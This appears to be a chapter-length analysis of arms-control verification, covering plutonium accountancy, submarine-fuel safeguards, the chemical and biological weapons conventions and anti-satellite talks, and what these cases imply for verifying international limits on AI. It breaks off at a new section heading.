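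In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in an underground test in Nevada. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* says the test was successful, had a yield below 20 kilotons, and confirmed that such plutonium could make a nuclear explosive. The government declassified that fact in July 1977. It had a policy reason to publicise it, because President Carter had indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States three months earlier. The department still withholds the exact yield and the amount of plutonium, saying both would help countries trying to build a bomb.

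Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used*, finds it ironic that a test that seemed to settle whether reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb "generated some of the most controversy". The controversy comes from the label, because in 1962 American officials had only two grades and called everything above 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade. They introduced an intermediate "fuel-grade", from 7% to 19%, in the 1970s. The plutonium in the test came from Britain, whose reactors then often discharged fuel early, and neither government has published its composition. Sceptics therefore argue that it may have been much closer to weapon-grade than the plutonium in today's used fuel. The test does show that a bomb can work with plutonium above the 7% line, but not how well one would work at 24%.

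In a 1997 assessment of options for surplus plutonium, the Department of Energy judged that a state using first-generation designs could build a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium with an assured yield of one or a few kilotons and a probable yield above that. It added that the United States or Russia, using modern designs, could make weapons from it that performed about as well as ordinary ones. Outsiders cannot check the second judgement because it rests on secret designs, but the reasoning behind the first is public. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calculated that a Nagasaki-type bomb would still explode with the force of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment, because the core would already be moving inwards and could not reverse at once.

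Some specialists disagree. Alexander DeVolpi, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, argued from the 1970s on that plutonium rich in plutonium-240 was of little military use. Günter Kessler, a German reactor physicist, later calculated that heat from the plutonium-238 in used power-reactor fuel would ruin the conventional explosives around the core of a crude bomb. This isotope makes up 1–2% or more of the plutonium in such fuel and gives off over 500 watts per kilogram. The usual reply is that a designer could conduct the heat away through metal, or insert the core shortly before use.

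The dissenters are right that a country able to choose will make weapon-grade plutonium, and no country is known to have built its arsenal from the power-reactor kind. But inspectors have to decide how much plutonium can go missing before it matters, and even an unreliable one-kiloton bomb is dangerous enough to guard against. The IAEA applies the same significant quantity, 8 kilograms, to all plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238. Material above that limit is hot enough to power spacecraft, and the plutonium in power reactors' used fuel is far below it. So although inspectors can measure the plutonium-240 share accurately, the agency does not raise the 8-kilogram threshold when that share is high.

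### Reprocessing in India and Japan

The composition of plutonium reveals little about its intended use, but the act of separating it might reveal more. India and Japan are both exceptions to Klyman and Piliero's claim that reprocessing has "no peaceful purpose", though India also shows why someone might believe it.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor on the condition that India use it for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied the heavy water. India had separated the plutonium at Trombay, near Mumbai, in a plant it had built to supply fuel for future breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. India had not joined the NPT, and the IAEA did not safeguard the reactor.

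The Indian government called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and spoke of uses in mining and earth-moving. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

An inspector at Trombay in 1973 could have established that India was reprocessing fuel, how much plutonium it had and that the plutonium was weapon-grade, but these facts would not have shown what the plutonium was for. Research reactors often discharge fuel early, so the CIRUS research reactor could have produced weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. India also had a real breeder reactor programme, and has since run a test breeder on plutonium fuel.

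Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, is the clearest civilian case. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, started construction in 1993, planned to finish in 1997 and has since postponed completion more than 25 times. At full capacity, the plant would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year and separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. Japan plans to mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel for power reactors. Several Japanese reactors have used this fuel, and France has used it in about 20 reactors for decades.

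Reprocessing therefore does have a peaceful purpose, but Klyman and Piliero would be right to make the narrower claim that a decision to reprocess is somewhat suspicious, even though it doesn't show what the plutonium is for. Most countries with power reactors run them without reprocessing, because fresh uranium fuel is cheaper. The size of a country's stockpile adds a little more evidence. In the mid-2020s Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored in Britain and France. This was about 5,500 significant quantities and far more than its reactors were using. Japan may have built up the stockpile to keep the option of a bomb, but the figures are also consistent with it having signed reprocessing contracts decades ago and then shut nearly all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

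Rokkasho's designers tried to make the product itself less suitable for bombs. The plant blends the plutonium with an equal amount of uranium before turning it into powder, so that no pure plutonium leaves the process. This is a weak form of denaturing, because a chemist can separate the two with the same kind of solvent the plant uses. The IAEA still classifies the powder as material that someone could use directly in a weapon, so at Rokkasho it has to rely on keeping count of the material.

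### Counting eight tonnes of plutonium a year

The "material unaccounted for" in a plant, usually shortened to MUF, comes from four quantities:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, including waste, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant of Rokkasho's size starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 310. Its MUF is 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 310, or 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs by the agency's measure.

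Those 40 kilograms may never have existed, because nobody can weigh the plutonium in used fuel directly. The operator dissolves the fuel, measures the volume of liquid in a tank, sends a sample to a laboratory to find the plutonium concentration, and multiplies the two. Each step has some error. The IAEA has long used 1% of throughput as the standard error it expects in a reprocessing plant's material balance, though careful operators can do better. For a throughput of 8,000 kilograms, that is 80 kilograms.

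With an error of that size, an annual balance can hardly detect the loss of one bomb's worth. If the agency accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, it has to set the alarm at 132 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms would trigger it only about 6% of the time. The agency could be 95% sure of detecting a theft only if the thief took about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

Measurement error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same. Small plants with good instruments can therefore meet the agency's goal by measurement alone, but a large commercial plant cannot. Any fixed limit on undeclared chip-hours would have the same problem if it were applied to ever larger data centres.

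Japan has already had a gap of this kind. In January 2003 the government acknowledged that its older and much smaller plant at Tokai had, over 25 years, produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected from calculations for the incoming fuel, a shortfall of about 3%. Within months, officials cut the figure to 59 kilograms, after allowing for plutonium in waste and for radioactive decay. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had stolen plutonium, but the remaining gap was about seven times the significant quantity, even though Japan was one of the most heavily inspected countries in the world.

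More frequent balances help detect a sudden theft. If the same plant works 50 weeks a year and takes a balance every week, each balance covers 160 kilograms, and 1% of that is 1.6 kilograms. The agency could set a weekly alarm at about 4.9 kilograms and raise a false alarm in no more than one theft-free year in 20. A theft of 8 kilograms in a single week would set off the alarm about 97% of the time.

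This is the favourable case because it ignores the error in measuring what is in the tanks and pipes at the start and end of each week. That error can easily exceed 1.6 kilograms, and it is no smaller for a week than for a year. The case also assumes that the thief takes the material quickly. Someone who removed 160 grams a week would have 8 kilograms after 50 weeks, but each weekly loss would be a tenth of the standard error. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, since they partly cancel. But if a badly calibrated tank reads 1% high every week, the bias adds up along with the theft, and the annual error is again 80 kilograms.

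Inspectors therefore also watch for movement. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines containment as containers, devices or structures that "prevent undetected access to or movement of nuclear material". If the seal on a store of plutonium cans is intact, inspectors need not measure every can again. Cameras can record anyone who approaches the store, and neutron detectors at doorways can detect plutonium being taken out. Where plutonium flows through a plant as a liquid, inspectors check during construction that the pipes match the drawings, and later monitor the level and density of liquid in the tanks. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japanese inspectors can analyse samples in an on-site laboratory instead of sending them to Austria.

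Someone who steals plutonium slowly enough to hide the loss within the measurement error still has to get it out of the building, so these methods can detect much of what the balance misses. Their reliability is harder to quantify. The agency can calculate the chance that an 80-kilogram error hides an 8-kilogram theft, but it has no comparable formula for the chance that a camera was pointing the wrong way or that an operator added a pipe nobody knew about. When cameras and seals fail, they also provide no measure of how much is missing. This may be why the IAEA (2014), in setting out its approach of evaluating each state as a whole, told its members that accountancy and its verification in the field would "remain at the core".

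### A military use that the treaty permits

All these methods depend on access. Japan can let inspectors move freely through Rokkasho because a commercial reprocessing plant holds few military secrets. A submarine reactor holds many, because details of its core would help an adversary judge how fast and how far the submarine can go. The reactor needs no air, so the submarine can stay submerged for months. A core of highly enriched uranium is compact and can last as long as the vessel, about 30 years.

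The NPT does not forbid such a reactor. It prohibits states without nuclear weapons from making "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and the safeguards agreements use the same words. The ban therefore covers explosives meant for civilian use but not military uses that involve no explosive device. A treaty member without nuclear weapons may power a warship with uranium enriched to 93%, but it may not set off a nuclear explosion, as India did in 1974, even if it sincerely wants only to dig a canal.

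Safeguards, though, apply to material in peaceful activities, and powering a warship is not one. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, a state that wants to use nuclear material in a permitted military activity must tell the IAEA. It must also confirm that it never promised to keep that material in peaceful use and that it will not make explosives from it. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that suspends normal safeguards only while the material is in the military activity and restores them as soon as it returns to peaceful use. During the suspension, the state keeps the agency informed of the material's total amount and composition. The agency must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

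Paragraph 14 weakens the rule on "purposes unknown" because it lets the state explain a gap that inspectors cannot fully check. If several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium are missing from the safeguarded inventory, the state can say they are fuel in submarines at sea.

No state used the paragraph in its first 50 years. Canada would have been the first, with its plan in the late 1980s to buy nuclear submarines, but it dropped the idea in 1989. Three countries are now working on such submarines, and the IAEA's Board of Governors discussed each of them under a separate agenda item on 18 November 2026, according to the titles listed in *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

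### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia would have the most dangerous material. Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it is to acquire eight submarines fueled with uranium enriched to between 93% and 97.3%, according to Rauf (2026) in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*. The amount of uranium in a core is secret, but independent analysts have estimated about 500 kilograms for the American Virginia class. At 93% enrichment, that would be nearly 19 significant quantities in each submarine.

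The fuel would also be very hard to reach. Australia is to receive complete, welded power units that never need refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the cores. Getting the uranium out would mean cutting into the submarine, removing fuel that becomes intensely radioactive once the reactor has run, and processing it in a shielded plant that Australia does not have. Inspectors could look for such a plant, and swipe samples could reveal work in it. Rauf, a former IAEA official and a persistent critic of paragraph 14, asks whether Australia could reverse its promises later. It could, but probably not quickly or unnoticed.

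The partners say the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared material, misused no declared plant and hidden no nuclear activity. In June 2026 they told the Board that talks on the arrangement were still going on, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). By then the agency had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. The partners have agreed among themselves that no nuclear material will go to Australia until the arrangement is in place. They have not explained in public how the agency would confirm that a welded unit still holds all its uranium without learning how the core is built, which is much harder than verifying that there is no reprocessing plant.

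Brazil's submarine would run on low-enriched uranium, below 20%, which nobody can turn into a practical bomb without enriching it further. But Brazil enriches uranium itself, with centrifuges its navy developed, and in 2004 it hid parts of them from inspectors behind panels to protect the design. It has never accepted the Additional Protocol, and the Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) calls such protocols voluntary. A verifier who ranked the two programmes by enrichment level would judge Australia's far more dangerous, but one who looked at the plants each country could use to turn its fuel into a bomb might well rank Brazil's first.

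The legal route differs too. Brazil and Argentina have a joint agreement with the IAEA and their shared inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Article 13 provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel. Brazil says it has been negotiating since 2022 for procedures that would let the IAEA verify non-diversion while protecting sensitive information about technology and operations. In November 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2025) noted that the talks had sped up and that the IAEA was regularly checking design information. There is time to get the procedures right, because the first submarine is 13 years behind schedule, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026).

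South Korea is at the earliest stage. The United States approved its plan in November 2025, and in September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Seoul had formally requested consultations under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) gives the mid-2030s as the target for launching the first vessel. Nobody has settled who will supply the fuel, so the enrichment level and the supplier's conditions are still open. South Korea accepts the Additional Protocol, and The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reported Grossi's approval of its stance in November. Rauf points out that in 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated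 plutonium in undeclared experiments between 1982 and 2000.

At the November Board meeting, China's ambassador, Li Song, argued that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, rather than the agency and Seoul alone in technical talks. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). China has a strategic interest in slowing down American allies' submarines, but it also has a fair procedural point. Paragraph 14 requires the agency's agreement without specifying who gives it, and the first arrangements will set precedents for any country that later wants to remove uranium from inspection for a lawful reason. Australia and its partners have partly conceded this by promising that Grossi will send the finished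 Australian text to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board would vote on it or merely take note.

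## Chemical plants, biological laboratories and satellites: agreements on technology that is hard to tell apart

Inspectors often cannot tell what nuclear material is for, yet nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts their visits. So safeguards can't work only because a weapons programme is easy to recognise, which is the usual explanation. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that governments let inspectors into nuclear plants because the inspectors could learn little else there. Their theory covers weapons of every kind, and they use it to predict that states will fail to control military AI.

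### Detection and disclosure

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe look for the explanation in the information that monitoring reveals. An arms control agreement has to let each side detect cheating without exposing secrets that an enemy could use. They argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard this is. Distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much damage the monitoring could do.

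They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a microbe grown for a weapon may be identical to one grown for a vaccine.
- Development pathways: if the military and civilian versions need different equipment and methods, a state cannot easily develop one under cover of the other.
- Deployment patterns: a missile in an underground silo looks nothing like a space rocket on a launch pad, even if the two share an engine.
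- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

Integration has two attributes, the range of a technology's uses and its marginal cost, which matters because cheap technologies spread. An inspector who examines a widely used technology may learn about other weapons that contain it, or about whatever is near it. If a treaty banned armed drones, inspectors visiting a civilian drone factory would also see how many drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best power systems work. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets and somewhat less about commercial ones, so they score integration separately for each.

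Combining the two properties gives four zones, with different predictions for each:

| Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 |
| No | No | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Yes | Yes | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none | 16 | Aircraft, warships, artillery |
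| No | Yes | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe split five of these by date because the technology had changed, which makes 29 episodes.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit ballistic missiles once these became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. When the two countries tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the United States therefore wanted to inspect both programmes. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown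 larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the improved ability to tell missiles from space rockets to differences between the rockets themselves.

They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. This total is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two people scored both the technologies and the outcomes. Motor vehicles, for instance, count as strong support because no treaty limits them, but it isn't obvious that any government wanted such a treaty. The episodes with records of negotiators' concerns are better evidence than the total.

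### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Nuclear technology is one of the episodes with good records. Vaynman and Volpe score it as hard to distinguish on all four attributes and cite a declassified American government document for each.

Gerard Smith, a State Department official, warned in 1955 that many countries could soon produce material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". A 1957 CIA report judged that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need "only relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme. A 1963 intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

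The low score is best read as a measure of how much access a verifier needs, because the documents describe what outsiders could know without entering a facility. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". Enrichment level can still be a good marker, since an inspector can easily tell 4% from 90%, but it helps only someone who has access to the uranium.

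On this account, governments granted the access because nuclear technology is so isolated. Nuclear weapons have a few strategic missions, civilian plants mostly make electricity, and both tend to be kept apart from everything else for safety and security, so an inspector at a power station learns nothing about a country's tanks. When West Germany was negotiating over the NPT in 1967, its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but only about nuclear technology. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

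The usual explanation of the NPT is political, that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of the bomb and pressed or paid other states to join. Vaynman and Volpe don't deny this, and their documents cannot show that states would have refused to join if inspections had revealed more. But the submarine cases give their argument some support, since states can suspend normal safeguards exactly where inspections would reveal how a warship performs.

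Iran is a harder case for their argument. They acknowledge that inspections could help an enemy target nuclear sites, but consider this a minor drawback because inspections reveal little about other forces. Iran's government, whose enrichment plants were bombed in 2025, probably considers it more serious.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors even though almost every industrial economy produces chemicals that could be used to make weapons. The convention entered into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it.

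The convention defines a weapon largely by what its owner intends. The treaty text published by the OPCW classes toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine is therefore legal when a waterworks uses it to treat water, but it is a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Nobody can evade this definition by inventing a new poison.

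Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can check the definition's second condition, that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". For example, dimethyl methylphosphonate is both a flame retardant and a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. A plant that makes 50 tonnes of it should have customers for about 50 tonnes of flame retardant. If its sales records cover only 20 tonnes, the owner needs to explain the other 30. The condition lets inspectors judge purpose partly by quantity, much as the phrase "purposes unknown" does in nuclear safeguards.

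To decide where to look, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different limits:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and some of their closest precursors, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, describes as having "little or no peaceful purpose". A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
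- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, including the flame retardant. For most precursors on this list, a plant has to be declared if it handles more than one tonne a year, and inspectors may visit if it handles more than ten.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics. The thresholds are 30 tonnes for a declaration and 200 for inspections.

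States also declare larger plants that make other organic chemicals, since many could switch to making more dangerous ones. The purpose test covers chlorine, but routine inspections do not track it because it is on none of the schedules.

At a declared plant, inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 OPCW inspections in over 80 countries from April 1997 to June 2014, including those at weapons stores and destruction plants. Inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so most of the sites had probably never been inspected after 17 years. Inspections at this rate may deter a firm or government from misusing a declared plant, but they are far less frequent than the monthly checks the IAEA aims for on Iran's most sensitive uranium.

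Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe report that industry pressed for limits on inspections. One result was the rules for managed access. During an inspection prompted by an accusation, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors enter only a limited number of buildings of their choice. It may also restrict chemical analysis to showing whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products, without revealing the rest of its composition. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

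Such accusations are handled through challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW must give that state at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection. On paper, these powers are stronger than any in the 1972 template for nuclear safeguards.

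No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first two decades. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in the country. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments are understandably reluctant to do so, because naming a building reveals some of their intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing there, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. Still, nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a government that was hiding something.

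The results elsewhere are mixed. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of cases in which states fell short of their obligations, through measures from informal clarification to technical assistance. But Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and went on using chemical weapons. In 2020 OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that its forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention is therefore decent evidence that states will accept inspections of a very common civilian technology,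 but weaker evidence that those inspections catch states determined to cheat.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it has no inspectors, and states share information mostly through voluntary annual reports. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

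In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to fix this. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. Under it, states would declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to a random selection of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that when delegates met that July, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and its ambassador, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

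Part of the objection concerned detection. Mahley said that relevant sites in the United States alone numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and that they kept changing. Any list of sites would therefore be incomplete and almost random, inspectors would visit only a random sample of it, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to be cheating. The American review had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

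The rest concerned disclosure. A rival could infer a company's market from its plant's capacity, or copy an efficient equipment layout. If the company used its right to keep things covered, competitors or hostile governments could say it had something to hide. The United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and did not want to reveal what it was preparing for.

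Talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) collapsed after the United States rejected it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol, and that delegates could not agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether it should blame the Americans. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision a "huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. The secretary of state, Colin Powell, suggested that the previous administration would probably have made the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on that administration's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

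If Harris was right, another American government would have accepted the same inspections of the same laboratories, as most other negotiating states were already willing to do, so the technology alone did not doom the agreement. The inspections might still have failed, but this suggests that "dead zone" is too strong a term for a case in which one government's judgement decided the outcome.

Comparing biotechnology with chemistry raises a further problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 identical scores. Both have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones, and both are little integrated in the military and widely integrated in the civilian economy. Yet they put chemistry in the zone where intrusive inspections can succeed and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify the placement of chemistry by the narrow military role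 of chemical weapons, but biological weapons also have a narrow military role.

Mahley's speech suggests differences between chemical plants and biological laboratories that the scores leave out. Chemical precursors are toxic and corrosive, and economics favours making them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. States could therefore require a declaration from every such plant, and an undeclared one would be suspicious for that reason alone. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, so an undeclared one is weak evidence of a weapons programme. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but someone with a vial of bacteria can grow more, so an inventory of bacteria is almost useless. The United States had an interest in making these arguments, but they don't depend on its good faith.

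Negotiators have since returned to verification. In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen it, which decides by consensus. After the group's ninth session in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates progress on inspections, because the draft would set up another working group on verification, and delegates were still arguing about what it should discuss and whether any arrangements it considered could be legally binding. The United States was among those raising the issue of legally binding arrangements. Russia and Iran had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions.

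The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and a review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Anti-satellite weapons

Weapons and civilian uses of space technology were easy to tell apart at first. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident it could recognise a Soviet satellite that carried a nuclear weapon. An American report in 1966 concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections, and the United States relied on its own intelligence.

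In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union turned to crewed space stations, which required spacecraft to manoeuvre close to each other and dock. Much the same skills can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck one. Satellites also became more useful, first to armies for finding and hitting targets and then to shipping companies and surveyors. By Vaynman and Volpe's scoring, space technology moved from the easiest zone to the dead zone in little more than a decade.

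The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but never reached an agreement. In the first round, Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The United States said it would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to check this. American officials also worried that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons. In 1982 the CIA warned that the Mir space station, then being planned, could hide military research, including work on anti-satellite weapons.

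In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that some systems built for other missions had an inherent anti-satellite capability, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. The administration acknowledged that inspections before launch could in principle show what a craft was for, but it did not want Soviet inspectors near its satellites. It said that disclosing such information could create an "unacceptable risk".

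Two facts suggest that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was a real problem and not just a pretext for the Reagan administration, which was developing an anti-satellite missile of its own. First, George Shultz, the secretary of state, gave verification as the reason for rejecting Soviet proposals in a private memorandum to Reagan, where he had less need of a pretext. Second, bad relations alone would not explain the failure to agree on satellites, because the United States and the Soviet Union did agree on missiles. They signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stuck, and in 1987 they accepted highly intrusive inspections to verify the elimination of shorter-range ones.

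### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, as satellites do. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so a verifier would need to see how a system works inside. But AI is also becoming part of many other weapons and products, and states will fear that even a limited inspection would reveal information about them. The tension between detection and disclosure will therefore "doom the prospects for cooperation", even when governments understand AI better.

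This extrapolates from data that exclude technologies like AI. Vaynman and Volpe limited their list to weapons and the platforms that carry them, so they left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and technologies used only for support, such as communications. AI, which they call an enabling technology, would mostly fall under these exclusions. They say that including such technologies would have strengthened their results, since most are hard to distinguish, widely used and free of treaty limits. But they also say that states had little to gain from limiting them. People campaign for a treaty on AI, which they don't do for technologies such as fuel pumps, so the absence of treaties on the excluded technologies is weak evidence about AI's prospects.

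The chemical case also gives some reason to doubt the forecast. The chemical industry is spread through the whole civilian economy, but inspections were still possible because states could decide which plants mattered and inspectors could work without learning every recipe. The comparison with AI is limited, though. Chemical weapons never became central to most armed forces, whereas AI may end up in nearly everything a military does, and Vaynman and Volpe treat military secrets as the ones states guard most closely.

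The right comparison also depends on what an agreement would limit. The forecast concerns controls on military uses of AI, where the comparison with biology fits because a model small enough to run on a few chips could be in any of a huge number of buildings. A limit on very large training runs would be more like chemistry, because such runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. There would be fewer sites to declare, and an undeclared site would itself be suspicious. This advantage would shrink if engineers learned to train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

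For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour instead of capabilities, so that observers can watch for the effects of an action without having to know what everyone possesses. Klyman and Piliero favour norms of behaviour for AI for similar reasons. One precedent is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Another is the United States' promise in April 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution urging others to do the same. Peaceful satellites are as hard to tell from weapons as they were in 1978, but radar can track the debris from a destroyed satellite.

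The drawback of a rule about behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. The Geneva Protocol did not stop Iraq from using poison gas against Iran in the 1980s. Identifying the culprit can also be slow. OPCW investigators took until 2020 to attribute the Syrian attacks of March 2017, partly because the organisation had no mandate to name the responsible party until 2018. A cyberattack that used AI could be even harder to trace, and a rule about behaviour would be of little use if the first misuse of an AI system was catastrophic.

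## Three experiments on recognising AI training from outside

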